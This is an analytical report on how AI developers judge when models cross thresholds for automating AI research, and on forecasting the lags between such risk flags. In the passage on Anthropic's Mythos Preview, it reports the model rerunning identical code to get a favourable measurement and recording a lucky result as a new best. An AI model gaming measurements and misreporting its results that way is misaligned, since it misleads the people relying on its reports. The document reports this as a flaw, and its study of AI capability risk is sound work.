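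| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open-source model on a chosen benchmark, with one processor and five hours | Share of the gap closed between the raw model and a version trained to follow instructions |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on debugging and on NanoGPT. OpenAI cautions that NanoGPT involves only a small training setup, so a good score does not show that a model could design and run the training of a leading model. The best human solution cuts training time by 72%, making training about 3.6 times as fast.

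In discussing the results, OpenAI compares only the debugging score with an indicative level for High. Astra fell short with a score of 32 out of 41 bugs, so the level must be between 33 and 41. The measurement is rough because there are so few bugs. If the 41 are typical of the bugs OpenAI's researchers meet, a score of 32 is compatible with a true success rate of about 63% to 88%.

None of the five tests directly measures the High threshold, which concerns the value of an assistant to every researcher at the company. The debugging test comes closest because its bugs delayed real experiments. OpenAI still has to judge how much research time a given score would save, and its researchers do much more than debug.

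OpenAI first rated a model High for automated AI research on 17 November, when it assessed GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of that rating on 3 September, as had two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. The High rating does not show how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved, because a rating records only whether a model reached the threshold. If the debugging test decided the rating, fixing one more bug might have been enough to change it.

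In the report on GPT-6.2, OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess the High threshold from others it ran for information. It also added an analysis of how AI self-improvement could lead to harm, like those it already had for biology and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks, but he doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most".

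The rating had little visible effect on the launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects. It has a section on cybersecurity but none on self-improvement.

### Anthropic's judgement of Mythos Preview

Anthropic can no longer use short research tasks to settle whether a model has reached the AI research threshold. It designed its own set to rule the threshold out, since a model that fails them probably cannot speed up research much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports that the model did so well on the tasks that they could no longer rule the threshold out. One task is to speed up the training of a language model. Anthropic equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of skilled work, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up.

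Anthropic nevertheless found that Mythos Preview did not reach the threshold, mainly because in the company's own daily use the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior staff. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. The company admitted that it is "inherently difficult" to show outsiders the basis for the judgement.

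Anthropic described several failures to illustrate the model's limits. Mythos Preview wrote a tutorial on hardware optimisation, and the user still found errors in it after asking twice for fact-checking. When another user asked it to make a program faster, the model finished the work and then ran about 160 more experiments. In most of them it reran identical code to try to get a favourable measurement, and it recorded one lucky result as a new best. Somebody has to find mistakes like these, which takes up some of the time the model saves.

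Testers outside Anthropic gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The model rediscovered four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, build and test those four. They also saw the model test hypotheses weakly and draw overconfident conclusions. The result may understate the model's ability, because it had too little time to run many experiments. But the problem was well defined and quick to check, unlike much AI research.

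Anthropic also surveyed 18 staff. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that further questioning would lower both numbers, as it had with the previous model, but it did not follow up. Even if the 18 were a random sample, one positive answer would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to 27% of all staff holding that view.

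Those who doubted the model said it struggled to manage vague, week-long tasks and was weak in research taste and in checking its own work. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### METR's review of the February risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that reached a similar conclusion about earlier models. It argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research was very low. METR reviewed that part of the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

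METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had miscounted one missing answer as a negative one. METR complained more broadly that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

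METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

METR wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

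The survey about Mythos Preview has some of the same weaknesses, since 18 people is a small sample and Anthropic did not clarify their answers. However, in April Anthropic addressed the possibility of a large speed-up without full automation. It considered this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already go into improving models. In its view, such a speed-up would need either a model able to replace many senior staff or one with extreme ability in a few central areas. Anthropic expected its staff to easily notice the second kind of model.

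### From faster tasks to faster research

How much automation a large speed-up requires depends on how much of the work AI can help with. Suppose that AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) for the unchanged part and *f*/*s* for the rest. The overall gain in output is therefore

gain = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

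Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the gain for different values of *f* and *s*:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Gain if *s* = 4 | Gain if *s* = 10 | Upper limit for any *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

If AI speeds up half the work (*f* = 1/2), the gain stays below twofold however large *s* becomes, because the other half takes as long as before. Doubling output therefore requires AI to speed up more than half the work, and a fivefold gain requires more than four-fifths.

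A model crosses a skill threshold by becoming good enough at that skill, and further improvement can take it well past the threshold. With a speed-up threshold, getting better at tasks that AI already does quickly adds almost nothing. If debugging takes up a tenth of researchers' time, a perfect, instant debugger increases their output by only 11%. When AI crosses a speed-up threshold therefore depends mostly on the work it still does badly, such as the vague, week-long tasks that Anthropic's staff described.

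The gain also grows faster as *f* rises. At *s* = 10, raising *f* from 50% to 60% increases the gain from 1.8 to 2.2, while raising *f* from 80% to 90% increases it from 3.6 to 5.3, a rise nearly five times as large. A forecaster who extended the early gains in a straight line would therefore predict that the later ones arrive later than they do.

These numbers illustrate METR's complaint about the February report. At *f* = 90% and *s* = 10, research output is more than five times as high, although people still do a tenth of the original work unaided. A developer that watches only for a model able to replace its staff could miss a speed-up of this size. But the numbers also support Anthropic's position, because a model has to be useful across most of the staff's work before the gain becomes dramatic.

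The formula assumes that people do the same mix of work with AI as without it, and that each piece must wait for the one before. In practice, researchers may run many experiments they previously wouldn't have had time for, or do other work while an agent runs. Both raise output, though the extra experiments are probably less valuable than those the researchers would have chosen first.

AI also creates new work, because people have to check what it produces. If checking takes a share *c* of the original time, the denominator grows by *c*. With *f* at 75%, *s* at 10 and *c* at 10%, the gain falls from 3.1 to 2.4.

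### Why a fourfold productivity gain may not double progress

Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI help. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this gain would speed up AI progress by less than a factor of two. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than staff reported.

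One reason is that ideas become harder to find as researchers work through the best ones, so twice the research effort yields less than twice the progress. In a simple model, multiplying research output by *u* multiplies the pace of progress by *u*<sup>*ε*</sup>, where *ε* is a constant below one. If doubling the pace requires multiplying output by about 40, then 40<sup>*ε*</sup> = 2 and *ε* is about 0.19. Quadrupling output then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

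Part of the reported gain may also be lost earlier, because total output may rise less than the speed of single tasks. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold rise in total output would require AI to speed up more than three-quarters of the work. This is hard to reconcile with the failures Anthropic described, so the staff may have been thinking mainly of tasks they choose to give the model. If Mythos Preview made half the work four times as fast, total output would rise by 60%, and the pace of progress by about 9% with *ε* at 0.19.

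METR's point about poorly calibrated answers applies to these estimates too, so the true gain could be well below fourfold. But Anthropic's estimate of how progress responds to research effort may also be wrong. If *ε* were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be just enough to double the pace, and Anthropic's conclusion would depend on the exact numbers.

The estimate also matters for comparing companies. OpenAI's High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher one capable assistant, which would at most roughly double research labour. If Anthropic's staff were four times as productive, Mythos Preview might have met that threshold in April, more than seven months before OpenAI flagged GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic could report that the same ability did not meet its threshold, because that threshold concerns the pace of progress, which takes far more to change.

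### Computing power as a separate limit

Researchers need computing power to test whether an idea works. A promising result in a small model may disappear in a large one, so developers repeat experiments at increasing scale before they rely on it. Faster researchers can produce more ideas, but they cannot test them all if the supply of chips stays the same.

In Amdahl's law, time spent waiting for experiments counts as part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. If a project spends 40% of its time waiting for training runs, then even AI that does everything else instantly makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. For a fivefold speed-up, waiting must take up less than a fifth of the original time.

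AI can loosen this limit by making better use of the same chips, and several of OpenAI's tests measure abilities that would help. A better kernel performs the same calculation in less time, and a better training script needs fewer calculations. Debugging also saves computing power, because an experiment with an unnoticed bug may have to run again. However, these savings have limits. The best human solution to NanoGPT cuts training time by 72%, which would reduce 40 days of waiting to 11, but only if the same methods worked on large models.

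More chips can also speed up progress without any help from AI, so Anthropic counts only acceleration that comes from AI and excludes gains from larger budgets, more staff or better tools. This makes its threshold more relevant to a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but harder to measure.

### Measuring a change of pace

Anthropic first checks whether the overall pace of AI progress has risen, reasoning that if it has not, AI cannot have accelerated it. It combined the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into an index, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then compared how fast its own best models' index scores rose recently with how fast they rose earlier. Recent progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the two periods.

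Most of that range would, on its own, meet a threshold of doubled progress. But few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different selection could have changed its score. Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the improvement, who said they had made the decisive advances without significant help from AI. The company gave outside reviewers more detail but withheld it from the public, so other readers must take this central claim largely on trust.

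The timing supports Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview. Any AI contribution to progress before its release must have come from earlier versions or earlier models. Whatever Mythos Preview adds to research will appear in its successors. A developer that waits for a measured speed-up will therefore flag the threshold some time after a model crosses it. This delay is less of a problem with a test of the model's skill.

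In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic looked into them and found that each was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Early impressions of a breakthrough are therefore poor evidence that a model has crossed the AI research threshold.

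Google DeepMind's statements in the autumn are harder to reconcile. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an above-trend score by one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

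However, in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more of the work just to keep the index rising at its old rate. Google DeepMind's lower threshold for AI research requires progress substantially faster than historical rates, so AI that only prevented a slowdown would not meet it. The pace could also have changed between October and late November, but a few weeks is a short time to observe a change. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, although both came from the company.

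The 88% figure is not enough to calculate the size of the speed-up. If the other 12% of code changes had taken a typical amount of time and now took none, and nothing else had changed, programming would be only 14% faster. But a person may now need only a minute to steer a change that once took a day, and programming could then be many times as fast. Estimating the speed-up with Amdahl's law would require Google DeepMind to publish how much time people spend on each change and how much of its research is programming.

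### Adding the cybersecurity gap to November 2026

Cybersecurity is the only domain in which OpenAI has flagged both High and Critical, and the ratings came 210 days apart. If the same gap applied to AI self-improvement, counting from 17 November 2026 would put Critical at 15 June 2027. Using the 183 days between the precautionary dates would give 19 May.

The June date is only meaningful if the distance from High to Critical is about the same in both domains, and nothing in OpenAI's definitions suggests that it is. In cybersecurity, both levels describe how well a model can attack computer systems, whereas in AI self-improvement the step is from one assistant per researcher to full automation. Doubling the distance moves the date to January 2028, and tripling it moves it to August 2028.

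The size of the required speed-up suggests that the step to Critical is long in AI self-improvement. One assistant per researcher at most doubles research labour, while Critical can require progress five times as fast as in 2024. Under the simple model of diminishing returns, progress at that speed would require 25 times the research output even if *ε* were 0.5, and about 5,000 times at the value implied by Anthropic's figures. A survey of present-day researchers cannot justify extrapolating that far, because fully automated research could respond differently to extra effort. More computing power since 2024 would also reduce how much AI has to contribute. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt that the step is as short as in cybersecurity.

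A model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold as a superhuman research scientist, without a measured fivefold speed-up. This could happen earlier, because OpenAI could judge it from tests of skill. But at METR's recent rate, the best time horizon would double about 1.9 times by mid-June, from 27 hours to about 100. A model with that horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two and a half working weeks. The June date would be plausible only if that horizon were enough for a superhuman research scientist. Much research takes months, and a 50% horizon on tasks that a computer can check is weak evidence of how well a model chooses which problems to work on.

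Progress after November would also have to continue at the same pace as between the two cybersecurity ratings. It could be faster, because a model rated High already speeds up its developer's research somewhat. It could also be slower if safety work or limited computing power slowed OpenAI down, as happened for several weeks before Astra's release.

Finally, OpenAI would have to recognise Critical AI self-improvement as quickly as it recognised Critical cybersecurity. It took 25 days to go from suspicion to a finding about Astra, using tests that lasted hours or days, but the speed-up route to Critical requires fivefold progress sustained for several months. If "several" means three, a flag on 15 June 2027 would require OpenAI's research to reach that pace by mid-March, only four months after the company first rated a model as equivalent to a good assistant.

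## Whether lags shorten or lengthen as general capability rises

OpenAI's second lag (285 days, from cybersecurity to AI self-improvement) was 1.40 times as long as its first (203 days, from biology to cybersecurity). Any forecast of a later flag depends on whether that lengthening will continue. Because a lag is the distance between two thresholds divided by the speed of growth,

second lag / first lag = (ratio of the distances) / (ratio of the speeds).

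Lags shorten if the rate of capability growth rises by a larger factor than the distances between thresholds do, and lengthen if it rises by a smaller one. Both sides can accept that AI improves faster now than in 2023. They disagree about how far apart the later thresholds are and whether progress in one domain carries over to the others.

### The case for shorter lags

If thresholds are evenly spaced, the lags between them shorten as progress speeds up. Suppose the pace of progress after each threshold is 1.5 times the pace before it. A first lag of 203 days would then be followed by lags of 135, 90 and 60 days. Even an endless series of such lags would total only 609 days, so every threshold would be crossed within about 20 months of the first flag. A shortage of chips or data would break the pattern at some point, but the first few steps require only a moderate speed-up.

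AI progress has sped up before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its benchmark index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose by 6 points a year until reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In an earlier analysis of several measures, it found that these models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as their predecessors.

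AI's help with research could cause further speed-ups. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

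At 14 index points a year, a single jump of five points would cut about 130 days from one lag and leave the later ones unchanged, whereas a lasting doubling of the rate would halve every later lag. Mowshowitz accepts that one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, could explain the scores of public models alone, with no other change in the rate of progress. The case for a faster rate depends on the scores of Anthropic's internal models.

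*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes how the speed-up could sustain itself. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable models. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, and the other two slightly stronger. Growth in computing power had not accelerated, so a twofold speed-up is evidence against the view that chips strictly limit the pace. Davidson still finds it plausible that chips will become the limit later.

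### How closely abilities move together

The case for shorter lags also depends on progress being general. Faster gains in programming would not bring a biology threshold closer if the two abilities were largely unrelated.

Researchers study this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation lies along a single dimension. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the largest dimension would account for little more than a twelfth of the variation. If the models differed only in one general ability, it would account for nearly all of it. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* all found one large dimension:

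| Analysis | Data | Variation along the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least eight scores | About 50% |

These figures partly reflect when the models were released. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything, which makes any two benchmarks look related. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warned that values tend to be higher for benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out that there was no real decline.

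Zhu also tested whether scores on the other benchmarks could predict scores on four tests of paid or multi-step work. A single average of the other scores explained most of the variation (77%). Three factors explained slightly more (81%), but did worse than the average under a different family of statistical methods. None of these analyses includes the tests behind OpenAI's flags.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers happen to work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds, but the lags could differ. In a contingent world, a developer that moved its effort from biology to programming would delay later biology thresholds, even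 if its index score rose quickly.

Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in its second-largest dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models did well on agentic tasks, which require many actions, and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. That pattern fits Anthropic's known priorities, but the dimension was only borderline significant.

Lags could get longer even if a common ability makes capabilities in all the domains rise together, because a developer could place the third threshold much further along the scale than the second.

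### The case for longer lags

A developer is likely to reach the easier thresholds first, and the remaining ones tend to demand more. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, for example, requires full automation. If the capability gain needed doubles from one threshold to the next, the developer has to progress twice as fast each time to keep the lags equal.

Training may also cause domains to advance at different rates, since the three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change.

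METR's November tests included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness could delay its full automation even while coding scores rise.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) offers more direct evidence that abilities are separating. On four benchmarks, the largest dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released since September 2024. However, the groups had only eight and four models, respectively, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Models also scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation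 to measure and can weaken correlations. Zhu's much larger sample dates from July 2026, well after reasoning models arrived, and still has a dominant dimension. Although Zhu used different benchmarks, this result makes a collapse of the dominant dimension unlikely.

The lag between two domains can lengthen as capability rises, even without any change in training, if the domains improve at different rates. In 2025, METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at similar rates, which would keep the lag roughly constant. Self-driving improved by only 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. If software doubles every four months, each extra doubling that a threshold requires adds 16 months to the lag between software and self-driving.

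Skill on tests does not remove every obstacle to real-world effects, and Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that real work is falling further behind test performance. These obstacles probably matter more for AI research than for cyberattack, because an attacker learns within seconds whether an exploit works, whereas a researcher may wait weeks for a training run. OpenAI's third flag therefore depended more on real-world constraints than its second did, and Critical AI self-improvement will depend on them even more.

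### The two lags measured in doublings

We can separate how much capability grew during each lag from how fast it grew by converting the lags into doublings of the time horizon. The second lag, 285 days, equals 2.6 doublings at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The result for the first lag depends on which estimate of the doubling time applied then.

| Doubling time assumed for the first lag | Doublings in first lag | Doublings in second lag | Ratio |
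|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's original trend | 0.95 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 135 days, ryan_greenblatt's estimate for 2025 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 3.6 months, the same as for the second lag | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The top row is a limiting case. It assumes that the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 between the two lags, which makes the second distance 2.7 times as long as the first. The lower rows are more realistic, because the seven-month trend began in 2019 and most of the acceleration came before OpenAI's first flag in July 2025. The second distance is still longer in all of these rows. It would be shorter only if the horizon had doubled in less than 78 days during the first lag.

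The lag may have shortened when measured in doublings of time horizon. tdo gives a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, the longest of any model when OpenAI flagged biology. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the day of the cybersecurity flag, and Cotra cites METR's estimate of about 12 hours for it. That is an increase of 2.7 doublings, or one every 75 days. The increase from 12 hours to the 27 that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 is only 1.2 doublings, less than half as many.

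The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to show which of the two distances is longer. METR's 95% range runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The distances would be equal at seven hours, and the second would be about 1.5 times the first at 5.3 hours. METR also changed its tasks between these measurements, so the three numbers do not come from the same test.

### The two lags measured in index points

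Epoch AI's trend line rises by a constant 14 points a year, which makes the first lag 7.9 points and the second 11.1. Their ratio is 1.40, the same as in days, because a straight line converts days to points at a fixed rate. The best actual scores at the time of each flag are more informative.

OpenAI's o3-pro had the highest score, 147.5, when the company flagged biology. GPT-5.3-Codex set a record of 156.2 on the day the company flagged cybersecurity. By November 2026 the record was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. The table compares these scores with the measured horizons.

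| Scale | First lag | Second lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 203 | 285 | 1.4 |
| Best index score, in points | 8.7 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Best measured horizon, in hours | 10.2 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Best measured horizon, in doublings | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The index suggests that growth sped up by about 45% while the distance doubled, so the lag became 40% longer. This result is firmer than the one measured in doublings. The two distances would be equal if GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 160.8, which is above the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for it, 159.7. However, the other two scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI and Globaia differ by about four points on GPT-4's score in March 2023, so the score of 174 may not be on quite the same scale. Even with four points subtracted from it, the second distance would be 1.6 times the first.

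METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a similar result if it also describes OpenAI. Suppose the pace doubled at the end of October 2025. The first lag then has 106 days at the old pace and 97 at the new one, while the second lag is entirely at the new pace. The average pace is therefore 1.35 times as fast in the second lag as in the first, and the distance covered is 1.9 times as great. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the change in pace, the distance ratio is between 1.6 and 2.2. This only partly confirms the result, because METR's public evidence relies heavily on a version of the same index.

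### Why the answer depends on the scale

The last two rows of the table come from the same three measurements. Going from 12 hours to 27 adds more hours than going from under two to 12, but fewer doublings.

Doublings need not be equal steps in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for tasks much shorter than those at issue here.

Distances in index points also depend on how the index is built. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as the model's ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but give different distances between models. The mix of benchmarks also changes as old ones become too easy. If the new ones mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers concentrate their training, the index can rise faster without a matching gain in other areas.

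Different scales have produced different estimates of the same acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in its index nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15. The trend in METR's horizons sped up by only 40%.

The ratio of 1.40 in days is the same on either scale, but its explanation and the expected next lag depend on the scale. On the index, growth sped up. If it speeds up by the same factor again and the next distance equals the last, the next lag will be 196 days. In doublings of the measured horizon, growth slowed to less than a third of its earlier speed. If it slows by the same factor again over an equal distance, the next lag will be more than 900 days. Both figures extrapolate from the same record, and neither is a good forecast.

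The timing of the crossings is also uncertain enough that the possible ranges for the two gaps between them overlap, so the gaps may not have lengthened at all. If they did, the index is the best available evidence on the cause, and it suggests that the third threshold lies further along the scale rather than that progress slowed.

### Changes in how readily developers raise flags

Lags can change even if models improve at a steady rate, because developers may become quicker or slower to raise flags. If OpenAI flagged biology on the day its models crossed that threshold, cybersecurity 28 days before the crossing and AI self-improvement 26 days after, both gaps between crossings would be 231 days. The entire 82-day difference between the lags would come from the timing of the flags. Timing differences this small are plausible, given that OpenAI took 25 days to confirm Critical cybersecurity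 after first suspecting it.

As models improve, they pass tests designed to rule out dangerous abilities, and those tests can then no longer rule them out, as Anthropic found with its research tasks. A developer that flags any ability it cannot rule out will therefore flag earlier, and its lags will tend to shorten. But a developer will flag AI research later if it waits for a measured speed-up first.

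Anthropic may already have had a delay of the second kind. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that the company has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, judging by METR's assessment and Anthropic's own policy. If Cotra is right, Anthropic crossed it by early November 2026, regardless of when it declares this.

The requirements attached to a flag could also affect the lag. A High rating in AI self-improvement does not currently delay a release. If OpenAI attached stricter requirements to that rating, future flags might come later for reasons unrelated to the models.

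### Observations that would favour each side

Index scores well above Epoch AI's trend would be evidence of faster growth. The trend projects a best score of 168.3 for 19 November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.7 to 174.4, so the record of 174 is high but within that range. The interval for 1 January 2027 reaches 176.4, and several models above it would be hard to explain without faster growth. Faster growth would shorten the lags only if the distances between thresholds did not grow as much, so forecasters would also need pass marks for the later thresholds, set before models reach them.

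Repeating Zhu's analysis separately for the models released in each six-month period would test whether the domains are moving apart. Restricting the dates removes most of the shared trend over time. If the largest dimension's share fell from one period to the next on benchmarks that were still hard, that would strengthen the case for longer lags, while a stable share would weaken it.

WeirdML and METR's judgement tasks are useful because developers have trained for them less. If scores on them began to rise as fast as programming scores, progress would look more general, and shorter lags would be more likely. If models stayed weak at designing evaluations while improving rapidly at coding, that would suggest a long wait for thresholds that require models to do all of a researcher's work.

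OpenAI and Google could help settle the dispute over real work by regularly publishing their internal time horizons for a fixed mix of tasks. If these horizons doubled as quickly as METR's, obstacles outside the tests would delay thresholds without lengthening the lags between them. If they kept falling further behind METR's, the lags would probably lengthen.

One more flag date would be weak evidence that lags are shortening or lengthening, since it could reflect a change in the models, the threshold or the developer's caution. Flag dates would be stronger evidence if developers published two in every domain, the date they could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold and the date they found that one had. OpenAI has done this for Critical cybersecurity, but not for AI self-improvement.

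## Advance warnings and expert forecasts compared with the lag

OpenAI publicly warned of its first biology and cybersecurity flags only one to three months before raising them. It based each warning on evidence from that domain, which a forecast based on the previous lag ignores. Outside forecasters look years ahead, but they forecast events other than flags.

### OpenAI's warnings

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June 2025, that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. The post gave no date for this, and OpenAI raised the flag 29 days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors" of o3, a reasoning model, to reach that level. OpenAI tests its models during training as well as before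 release, so by June it may already have had results from the model it flagged in July.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI warned three times:

- On 18 November 2025, 79 days before the flag, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) rated that model below High but predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future".
- On 10 December, 57 days before the flag, the company wrote in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.
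- Shortly before the flag, chief executive Sam Altman announced that updates to Codex, the company's coding agent, would reach High and start shipping the following week, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*.

Only Altman's warning included a date. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI released eight days after the December warning, fell short of High. The warning was about what each new model "could" do, so this result did not contradict it, but anyone who expected the very next model to reach High was wrong. Forecasters could still use the warnings at a time when they could not use the lag, because OpenAI had raised only one of the two flags needed to measure it.

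On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity. It was reporting test results for Astra, whereas in 2025 it had described models it had not yet named. The August announcement was already a precautionary flag, so it gave 25 days' notice of the finding but no notice of the flag.

### Capture-the-flag scores as a leading sign

OpenAI supported its December warning with scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early January 2026, about a month before the flag. OpenAI did not publish the score it required, but 76% was too low, so the line crosses the required score between mid-November and early January.

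That forecast would have been too early because other evidence decided the rating. The last model below High and the first model flagged as High had the same score on these challenges, so rising scores were a useful sign that High was getting closer, but they could not be used to predict which model would reach it.

The jump also depended on how OpenAI ran the test. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the company's first model trained to continue a task across several context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and OpenAI let it use up to ten. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*) that this ability to work for long periods was the "forcing function" behind the December warning. He also said a defended network would easily catch the brute-force attacks this ability makes possible.

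Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of this feature and found it no better at hacking than GPT-5. Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. A forecaster who saw only Irregular's results would have had no reason to expect a flag within 79 days. The two sets of results are compatible if most of the gain came from longer runs.

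Results on OpenAI's simulated networks showed the same trend as its capture-the-flag scores. OpenAI reports results for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on four older scenarios. GPT-5 failed all four, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all. The newer model also passed two of four new scenarios, partly solved a third and failed the one OpenAI considered most sophisticated. The results available in November 2025 therefore showed both rapid improvement and a specific remaining weakness.

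### Notice for AI self-improvement

In its November 2025 system card, OpenAI assessed the same model for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It predicted that models would soon cross the High threshold in cybersecurity, and that flag followed 79 days later. For self-improvement, it reported modest gains on its tests and made no such prediction, and that flag followed 364 days later. OpenAI's evidence therefore distinguished a near threshold from a more distant one, which the lag between the biology and cybersecurity flags cannot do. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI did not forecast a long wait for self-improvement.

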